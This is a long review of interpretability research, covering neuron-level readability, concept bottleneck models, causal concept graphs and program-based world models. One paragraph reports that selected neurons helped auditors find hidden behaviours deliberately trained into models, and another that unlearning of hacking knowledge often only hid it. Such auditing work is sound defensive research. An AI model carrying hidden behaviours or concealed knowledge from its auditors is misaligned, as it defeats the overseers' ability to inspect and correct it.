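Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to output in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the same technique to study models' internal reasoning in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap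 sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The true figure could be higher, because the J-lens may miss contributions that do not correspond to anything the model could easily output in words.

Shone and Dunlap answer two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that a concept's representation can change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

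The other objection is that networks spread a single fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they do, since researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could read the list of neurons behind an answer, although the list might be long.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that these findings can be reconciled with those from small networks that learned to use superposition. A transformer may use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Compression is more useful in the stream, since every layer writes to it and it has fewer numbers per position than an MLP has neurons. Using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the benefit probably wouldn't justify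 correcting the resulting errors.

Linsefors also points out that when Bushnaq and colleagues split up the weights of a small language model, they found fewer active MLP components than neurons. If networks packed many extra features into their neurons, one would expect more components. If this is right, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, even if people can read MLP neurons directly.

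Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also usually do worse than trained probes, but unlike SAEs, neurons need no training beyond the model's own. The selected neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models.

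Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this, because a model can do as badly on a test when its knowledge is hidden as when it is gone.

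### The number of neurons grows with the model

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found how many neurons had to stay active per token to keep loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The same happened, less dramatically, in the other three families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

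| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from how the study sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms (0.058 for a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3.0) and the standard is stricter for them. This difference seems unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase.

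The study also raises doubts about the original measurement. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. It is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

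Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because the router sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

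Individual neurons may still be readable, but an explanation that covered each of them would be very long. At one second per label, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons for a single token.

The circuit for verb agreement had only about 200 neurons because it only had to account for the model's preference between two forms of one verb, while everything outside the circuit stayed at its average. The larger counts cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. People who want to know why a model chose one particular word over another may therefore still get an explanation that involves few neurons.

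### Readable parts and explained behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions online, but some prominent researchers were unconvinced. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of causal abstraction, called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the most advanced models work, and thought the essay would make the public too optimistic about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. *Media Monitor* reports all three responses.

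The charge that this view is only a hunch is somewhat weaker now, because the tests by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap came out a few weeks later. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. It is unclear how to measure the share of a model that researchers understand, but that share could be close to zero even if 90% of poles have readable labels. A label describes when a neuron fires or what it contributes, but explaining behaviour also requires describing how the neurons interact.

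In the equality task, labelling individual neurons correctly may not reveal which rule the network follows. Suppose researchers have correctly identified one neuron that fires when a = b and another that fires when c = d. They still do not know whether the network outputs true when both neurons fire, when at least one fires, or when both or neither fire. If neither pair is equal, the first two rules give false and the third gives true. To find out which rule the network follows, researchers have to trace how later parts of the network use the two neurons, then change the neurons' activations and see how the output responds.

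The relevant variable may also not belong to any one neuron. In the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on this task, the two equality variables lay along directions that involved multiple neurons. That network was small and was not a transformer, so the result does not refute Cammarata's claim about language models, but it does show that a network can solve a task with variables that people would miss if they looked only at individual neurons.

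Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the essay too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The neuron descriptions cover only the MLPs, so even a complete set would leave out attention.

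## The view that networks should be built around human concepts and causal graphs

Causal abstraction, circuit tracing and neuron labelling are all ways to work out what a network does after it has been trained. Some researchers would avoid this problem by building models whose intermediate steps people can read from the start, especially when a wrong decision could seriously harm someone.

### Rudin's argument

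In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the common practice of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. If the imitation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and people cannot tell which cases those are. If it agreed on every case, the black box would be unnecessary.

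An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending. The formula included race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the formula could include race even if COMPAS does not.

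Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. One example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

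An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

(share of training cases the rules get wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. The formula resembles Søgaard's for summarising a network, but it counts errors on the data rather than disagreements with a network. Because the rules are the model itself, they cannot misrepresent it.

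Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

The usual reply is that the evidence mostly concerns structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of offences. Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer applies "particularly when the data are structured". In a project on New York's electrical grid, for example, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct its data. Unlike the columns of such tables, single pixels have no meaning of their own, and nobody has written a short list of rules for recognising a bird from its pixels. Rudin thinks that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without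 losing accuracy, but the article gives much less evidence for this. The argument therefore seems strong for courts and credit scoring, but weaker for the tasks that made neural networks popular.

The argument for discarding the black box is also less convincing for images and text. A short causal model might perfectly describe how a network's output depends on the objects in a photograph, but people would still need the network to find those objects.

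### Concept bottleneck models

One way to combine the two is to let a network do the recognising and keep the reasoning simple. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed this older idea for modern networks. The first part of the model, g, turns an input x into values for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, makes the decision from those values alone:

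concepts = g(x)

decision = f(concepts)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the decision is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Developers can convert an ordinary network by giving one layer one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. They need training examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer.

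Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow (the numbers here are invented). It multiplies each concept's value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. If the total is positive, the model predicts a Savannah sparrow.

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
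| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model has missed the stripes, so the total is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.5, and it predicts Le Conte's. A birdwatcher who sees the stripes can set the stripes value to 1 without knowing either species. The total becomes 3 + 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.2, and the prediction changes to Savannah. Under the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗᵒᵗᵃˡ), the probability of Savannah rises from 38% to 90%.

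The standard test for these models is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts from it. An ordinary network named the wrong species 17.5% of the time. A bottleneck model was wrong 24.0% of the time when its two parts were trained separately, and 19.9% when they were trained together. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

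Those corrections came from existing labels, which assumes that people always identify concepts correctly. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the idea on people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Those without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's verdict were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw its six concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the groups with help were not statistically significant, and the model alone was right about 80% of the emails.

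The concepts were more useful when the model was wrong. Participants who saw the concepts but could not change them correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the model's verdict. In a second study, 342 people classified sparrows of the two species. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve people's accuracy only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them.

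### Concept leakage

A correction makes sense only if each value measures its intended concept. Suppose two species both have striped chests. The value for "striped chest" should be 1 for both, but a network trained to name species may learn to give 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other. The second part of the model can then use this difference, which has nothing to do with stripes, to tell the species apart. This is concept leakage, in which extra information passes through the concept values. A person would read both values as "striped", and correcting 0.90 to 1 might change the predicted species.

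In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how accurately bird species can be identified from concepts alone. They gave classifiers the concept labels that people had assigned to each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used concept models. The concepts could support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because only one person labelled each photograph and an image model can detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels omit. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

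Much of the trouble comes from the labels used in training. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concepts, decided by majority vote, to reduce errors, so a photograph in which the bird's legs are hidden still has a label for leg colour. These labels agree with what people reported seeing in individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the models match the labels about 95% of the time. To do this, a model has to infer concepts that are not visible, presumably by recognising the species first, although it is supposed to identify the species from the concepts.

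To find where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues let each concept score depend only on a small patch of the photograph, 33 pixels square. A simple classifier's accuracy at naming the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. Small patches did not fully solve the problem, because with the shared species labels the model still often scored concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head, which is very distinctive for each species.

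Concept embedding models can leak information in an additional way, because they give each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. When trained on the labels for individual photographs, one such model named the species correctly 67.5% of the time. A classifier given only its concept scores reached 52.2%, while one given the lists reached 68.6%. The team also tested the version trained on species labels by blurring the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

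Some researchers argue that leakage can be harmless or even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. This fairly defends the models' accuracy, but it does not support the claim that the concepts explain their decisions.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

Even without leakage, a concept bottleneck has a simple causal structure in which every concept affects the decision directly and none affects another. If an insurer's model has concepts for smoking and lung disease, changing "smokes" to "does not smoke" leaves the lung disease concept unchanged. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, instead connect the concepts to one another in a graph that also includes the final decision.

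The model usually learns this graph during training. It keeps a table of weights with one entry for every possible arrow between two concepts. The starting weights depend on how uncertain one label remains once the other is known, which can differ between the two directions. Training adjusts the weights along with the rest of the network, drops arrows below a threshold and penalises loops. For two concepts joined by arrows of strengths a and b in opposite directions, the penalty is proportional to a²b², so it is zero only when a or b is zero. If any loops remain, the method deletes their weakest arrows.

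Developers can also supply the graph, either from experts or from a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for graphs that fit the statistical patterns in the labels.

To make a prediction, the model first estimates the concepts that have no arrows leading into them, using the image. It then follows the arrows and computes each of the others as

concept = f(concepts with arrows into it, u)

where u is further information from the image that has no human name. In a graph learned from small photographs, for example, "beak" leads to "bird".

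Developers can intervene on a concept as in any other causal model, and the model then recomputes everything further along the arrows. A counterfactual question concerns a particular case, such as what the model would have predicted for this photograph if the person had been wearing lipstick. Answering it takes three steps:

1. Work out u from the photograph.
2. Set "wearing lipstick" to 1 and remove the arrows into it.
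3. Recompute the other concepts with the same u.

In one such example, the model initially predicted that a face was smiling, had no lipstick or heavy makeup, and was not "attractive" (a label in the data). After the change, it still predicted a smile, but now also predicted heavy makeup and "attractive".

Dominici and colleagues tested the models on four datasets. Checkmark is a small artificial problem with four variables, dSprites contains simple shapes, CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and CIFAR10 contains small photographs whose concepts were extracted automatically. The table gives the percentage of all labels, including the concepts, that each model predicted correctly.

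| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Causal graph, learned in training | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |
| Causal graph, from a discovery algorithm | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | not tested |

With the learned graph, performance is up to two percentage points lower than the opaque network's, a small loss that the paper describes as matching it. However, these datasets are much easier than the work people now give to large models, and an average over all labels could hide a larger loss on the label that matters most.

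Correcting one concept in these models can also fix others that depend on it, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck it changes only the final decision. On CelebA, Dominici and colleagues report that seven corrections improved accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 percentage points, and accuracy on concepts alone by up to 25 points. The paper's plots of these gains have axes marked only up to 10, so their exact size is uncertain. The corrections again came from the correct labels, not from people.

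The graph also lets developers stop one concept from influencing another. If a model uses gender to predict income, they can hold constant every concept that gender directly influences, and changing gender then has no effect on income. In tests this reduced the influence to exactly zero, as the design guarantees. In an ordinary bottleneck on CelebA, the same procedure left about 98% of the influence.

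These guarantees apply to the named concepts and arrows. The models also represent each concept with lists of numbers, much as concept embedding models do, and those models leaked badly in the bird audit. Dominici and colleagues use the correct concept values in part of the training to reduce leakage, but accuracy scores cannot show whether this worked, so the audit would have to be repeated on these models.

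### Training a network to match a causal model

Developers can also train an ordinary network to follow a causal model they have chosen, without adding a layer of concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Developers fix the alignment map and adjust the network's weights, which is the reverse of distributed alignment search.

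At each step, they perform the same interchange intervention on the network and on the causal model. They treat the causal model's output as the correct answer and adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer. Training minimises

Σ difference(network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the same swap)

over many pairs of base and source inputs, usually together with the ordinary training error. If the sum over all pairs reaches zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

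Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h₁ stands for the first input. Copying the first input from the source makes both inputs 1 in the causal model, which outputs true. In the network, the total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap raised some of the weights and lowered the threshold to about 0.95. The same swap then gave about 1.08, and all 32 swaps passed.

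A larger test used grids of four handwritten digits. The digit in the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. The test grids contained digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. A network with standard training was right on 99% of the training grids and none of the test grids. Interchange intervention training raised test accuracy to 94%, and IIA on the test grids from 21% to 95%.

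This success was only partly due to the causal model. The developers had also specified that all four positions hold the same kind of thing, so they could swap digits between positions. Without those swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. Cutting up the training grids and rearranging their digits alone gave 91%.

A language task separates the two explanations better. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related. Training on rearranged sentences produced excellent accuracy but a very low IIA, so BERT had learned to answer correctly without following the intended causal model. Interchange intervention training brought both scores close to 100%. This is good evidence that the method changes how a network reaches its answers, not just which answers it gives. On one test of following directions in a grid, however, the method alone gave the right sequence of actions only 0.26%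 of the time.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. The causal model was a simplified version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing insulin treatments. The typical prediction error fell by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes after a meal and by about 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes. All the patients were simulated too, so the causal model had an advantage it might not have with real patients. Esponera and Cinà also warn that the method will impose a mistaken causal model as readily as a correct one.

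Other researchers use the method for the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin rejects. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write explanations of an already trained classifier's decisions about images with text, such as whether a meme is offensive. A copy of the classifier has to reach the same decisions from the explanation, and its neurons have to respond to swaps as the original's do. But the copy receives the language model's scores for every possible word, not just the words it writes. This could allow a form of concept leakage, because the scores could carry information that a reader of the explanation would never see.

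### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A graph of a model's concepts shows what causes the model's predictions, which may differ from what causes the events it predicts. For example, if a model predicted Cheryl's migraines from the bananas she eats, changing its "banana" value would change the prediction, even though her potassium deficiency causes the migraines.

Koh and colleagues note that swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Dominici and colleagues imagine a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, then heart attacks from smoking. It might predict heart attacks well even though it reverses the causal relation between smoking and cancer. According to *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model can be causally transparent without being causally reliable. D'Elia's doctoral research proposal, *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*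 (2025), goes further and calls concept-based models "essentially associative".

The CelebA examples show that these arrows can have little to do with causes outside the model. In one published graph, an arrow leads from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", so changing the lipstick could not affect attractiveness, yet in the counterfactual example it did. The two examples seem to come from different learned graphs. Both graphs reflect which labels people tended to give to the same photographs, so neither is a discovery about faces.

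Causal discovery algorithms do not remove this difficulty, because they use only the correlations among the labels. A graph based on experiments or well-tested theory can describe real causes, as the blood sugar simulator does to some extent, but then people supplied the causal knowledge and the network learned to follow it.

The model's own graph is still the right one for explaining a network's behaviour, even when it is wrong about the world. If a model predicted a heart attack because it relied on a mistaken rule, the explanation needs to include that rule. Problems arise when a patient or doctor takes the explanation as advice about what to change.

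### Concept-based language models

Most of these methods assume a fixed list of concepts, which is realistic for describing sparrows or knees but not for everything people ask a language model. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that labelling concepts takes a lot of expert work even for ordinary classifiers. Language models can write the labels instead, but their labels vary in reliability, so Li and Huai developed a way to measure the labels' uncertainty and account for it during training.

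*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model for the second part of a bottleneck, where it reads the names of the concepts found in an image and reasons about them to reach a decision. Because it relies on what the names mean, the usual kind of leakage should not occur. However, the system has difficulty making up for a very uninformative set of concepts, and running a language model for every decision is slower and more expensive.

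A bottleneck can also be ordinary text. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) has a language model summarise what a student seems to know, based on their earlier answers. A second model then predicts the student's next answers from the summary. In one example, a 128-token summary led to two wrong predictions out of four, while summaries of 256 and 512 tokens led to none. The example covers only one student, but it illustrates the trade-off that a shorter summary is easier to check but leaves out more of what the prediction needs.

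*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as something they can design into language models, and identifies the stages at which they might do so. It does not compare these options experimentally.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) tests a related design, in which the model predicts a "concept" covering several tokens as well as the tokens themselves. This raised a GPT-style model's score from 37.2% to 41.1% on predicting the last word of a passage, but lowered it from 53.6% to 52.1% on working out what a pronoun refers to. However, the model learns these concepts itself, as codes that people would have to interpret like any other feature. The scores therefore do not show how much performance a general-purpose language model would lose if all its reasoning had to pass through concepts that people had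 chosen. The bird models suggest that the loss could be large once developers prevent leakage.

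## The view that knowledge should be held in explicit programs and world models

Concept bottleneck models make one layer of a network readable and leave the rest unchanged. A more radical proposal is to store knowledge entirely in a program rather than in the weights. The program would be a hierarchy of parts that people can inspect, test and reuse separately. It would be a world model, predicting what will happen next from the current situation and a possible action. Supporters accept that the program might be too large for anyone to read in full, but they hope that people who know how it is organised could still find and check the part they need.

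### "Goal: Understand Intelligence"

Mayer (2024), in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, set out a version of this proposal in a short forum post. Together with Mayer's comments below it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training "grow" them.
2. The most important algorithms build a world model that supports prediction, planning and the combination of existing knowledge.
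3. These algorithms would never change. Only the world model would, which would make the system easier to reason about.
4. People who understand the algorithms would know what form the learned knowledge takes, and could force it into forms that are easier to read.
5. They could then give the system one narrow but decisive task.

Mayer is confident that people can discover such algorithms but does not argue for this in the post. The most important claim for explanation is that knowing the algorithm reveals the form of the knowledge. Mayer compares this to the advice not to use "goto", a command that makes a program jump to another line. Programs without it are easier to follow, whatever they do.

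*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* similarly proposes a world model in a symbolic language, with an "organized top-down hierarchical structure" that lets people quickly find specific information. Reading the model should be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once. If every part divides into ten smaller ones, nine choices are enough to reach any of a billion entries. But an entry explains little if it depends on thousands of others, so the parts would also have to be nearly independent, as in Simon's near-decomposable systems.

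Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, posed a dilemma in the comments on Mayer's post. If programmers have to write facts such as "tires are black" into the source code, the project is impractical. If a learning algorithm works out these facts from unlabelled data, it will produce a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

Mayer accepted that the world model would be large and its entries unlabelled, but thought that even this would be progress, since people understand the internal structure of neural networks less well. Mayer's example was a network that uses Fourier transforms to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Written in Python, the network's method would be harder to read than the obvious program, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder.

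Byrnes replied that the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters, which is unrealistic for any real-world task. A fairer comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

Byrnes also pointed out that today's AI already has fixed, readable algorithms for training and running networks, and that only the learned contents are unreadable. This is a strong objection, because a readable learning algorithm does not guarantee readable knowledge. Mayer's proposal improves on neural networks only if the algorithm also forces the contents into a good structure, and Mayer had not yet worked out how it would.

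In a related discussion, a defender of programs cited game engines and epidemic simulators, which people can build and improve even though they may be too complex for any one person to understand. However, people wrote and named the parts of those programs, and a learned world model would have to acquire its structure some other way.

Another commenter warned Mayer against explaining thought by listing faculties, such as one that recognises a sofa and another that works out how to turn it through a doorway. Such a list does not explain where the concept of a sofa comes from. Mayer agreed and called building a world model the main problem.

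### How DreamCoder builds a library

There is already a working example of a system that builds its own concepts, though on much smaller problems. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented a system that learns to write programs and collects useful pieces of them in a library. Each task consists of a few examples, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", and the system has to find a program that fits them. It repeats three phases:

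- In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, and prefers those that are short when written with the current library.
- In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the solutions to bring out what they have in common, and adds the most useful shared pieces to the library.
- In the dreaming phase, it invents tasks by running random programs made from the library, and trains a neural network on these and on earlier tasks to guess which routines a task needs.

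The abstraction phase looks for the library that roughly minimises

(length of the library) + Σ (length of each solution when written with the library)

Suppose a fragment of 10 symbols appears in six solutions, taking up 60 symbols in total. Storing it once and using a one-symbol name in each solution takes 10 + 6 = 16 symbols. If only one solution contained the fragment, storing it separately would increase the total from 10 to 11, so the system would not do so.

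When DreamCoder worked on lists of numbers, it learned a routine called filter, used it to build one for the maximum, used that to find the nth largest element, and finally sorted whole lists. One way to write such a chain is:

filter(list, test) = the elements that pass the test

maximum(list) = the element that filter keeps when the test is "no element is larger"

largest(list, n) = maximum(filter(list, "at least n − 1 elements are larger"))

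sort(list) = largest(list, 1), largest(list, 2), and so on

One way to find the second largest element of the list 7, 2, 9, 4 is to keep the elements that are smaller than at least one other, which are 7, 2 and 4, and take their maximum, 7. Sorting the list in descending order gives 9, 7, 4, 2, where 7 is second.

A typical sorting program used five calls to the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The number of programs to search is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With 10 options and 32 steps, there are 10³² programs. Adding 20 routines to the library raises the number of options to 30, but if the program then takes only five steps, there are 30⁵,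 or about 24 million, programs to search.

The neural network reduces the search further by ruling out unlikely options. The network may be as opaque as any other, but it only suggests candidates, which DreamCoder then tests on the examples. Once the system has found a program, people can explain what the program does without understanding the network that helped find it.

Ellis and colleagues report that learning a library raised the share of 108 text-editing problems DreamCoder solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%. DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, starting with arithmetic and general routines for handling sequences. It first built the operations of vector algebra, then a general inverse-square rule that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

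Deeper libraries, in which more routines build on other routines, correlated with more solved tasks (0.79). This correlation is weak evidence that depth helps, because both increase during training. Tests that removed parts of the system are more convincing. In drawing pictures and building towers, the full system solved nearly all new tasks, while no version without library learning or the neural network solved more than 60%.

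These results show that a system can learn knowledge in readable layers when people choose a narrow domain and supply suitable tasks. DreamCoder typically trained on 100 to 200 tasks at a time, and people had to inspect its library afterwards to recognise what the routines did. This was possible for around 20 list routines, but inspecting a billion would be much harder.

DreamCoder also returned to the same tasks repeatedly, so it could identify which pieces were worth keeping. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which people and models must form abstractions before they are given the next tasks.

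Robots can use learned libraries too. In one comparison from *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a simulated robot opened a drawer by combining learned routines for locating the handle, planning a grasp and moving the handle, while a system that wrote the code from scratch failed. The published comparisons are individual examples, so they do not show how often the library helps.

### World models made of programs

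DreamCoder's programs solve separate problems, whereas a world model has to predict how a whole environment will change. WorldCoder had a language model write one Python program to describe everything in an environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that finding such a program is intractable even for Atari games. Their system, PoE-World, has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each for one causal rule. One rule might be that the player dies when touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a speed of 2.

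Each small program, or "expert", gives a probability to every possible value of whatever it predicts. The system combines them as

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

where each θ is a learned weight that sets how much that expert counts. Suppose the player presses "left" next to a wall. The "left" expert gives a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to staying still, while a wall expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. If their weights are 1 and 2, moving scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and staying still scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Dividing each by their sum gives a 10% chance of moving and a 90% chance of staying still. An expert with no opinion gives every option the same probability and so has no effect.

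PoE-World starts from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames of play. The language model writes experts to account for what happened, an optimiser fits their weights, and the system deletes experts with very low weights. It repeats these steps as it gathers more experience, and a separate planner uses the resulting world model to choose actions. The table compares PoE-World with PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network to play by trial and error.

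| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the difference in points at the end of a game to 21, so PoE-World still lost heavily. It had played for at most 3,000 steps, however. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player reached a key. PoE-World reached it in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on a rearranged level for which it had no recording.

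PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The shorter program was easier to read but wrongly predicted that the player could fly. Even the longer one predicted the whole next scene correctly on only 31% of randomly chosen frames. If one room of a 1980s video game takes thousands of lines, a program for everything people discuss in text would be enormous. People can read PoE-World's rules one at a time, but where several rules apply at once, they also need to know how the rules are weighted.

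Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that dividing knowledge into parts is separate from writing it as code. A program can be a single tangled block, and developers can divide a neural network into modules. PoE-World relies on an object detector that the team had to adapt by hand to each game, so people had already decided what the symbols referred to.

Newer systems do some of this work themselves. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tests one such system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The system writes code to find objects in the pixels and predict how they will change. It checks the program against every move it has recorded, and a language model repairs the program whenever a prediction fails. The system also keeps notes in plain English on ideas that are still too vague to put into code.

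With this system, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 25 public games. Its score, which measures how efficiently it plays compared with people, rose from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.5% to 84.3%. The system also adds planning and a method for choosing informative experiments, so the code alone does not explain these gains. When Courtis and colleagues removed the part that tracks uncertainty about what actions do, the score fell by about 20 points.

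They also compared ways of organising the program. Grouping rules by object type only where this was easy worked better than putting everything in one function or dividing the rules strictly by type. The comparison used a single game, but it suggests that a rigid hierarchy can be worse than a loose one. The program explains only part of the system's behaviour, because an opaque language model writes the code and helps decide what to try next.

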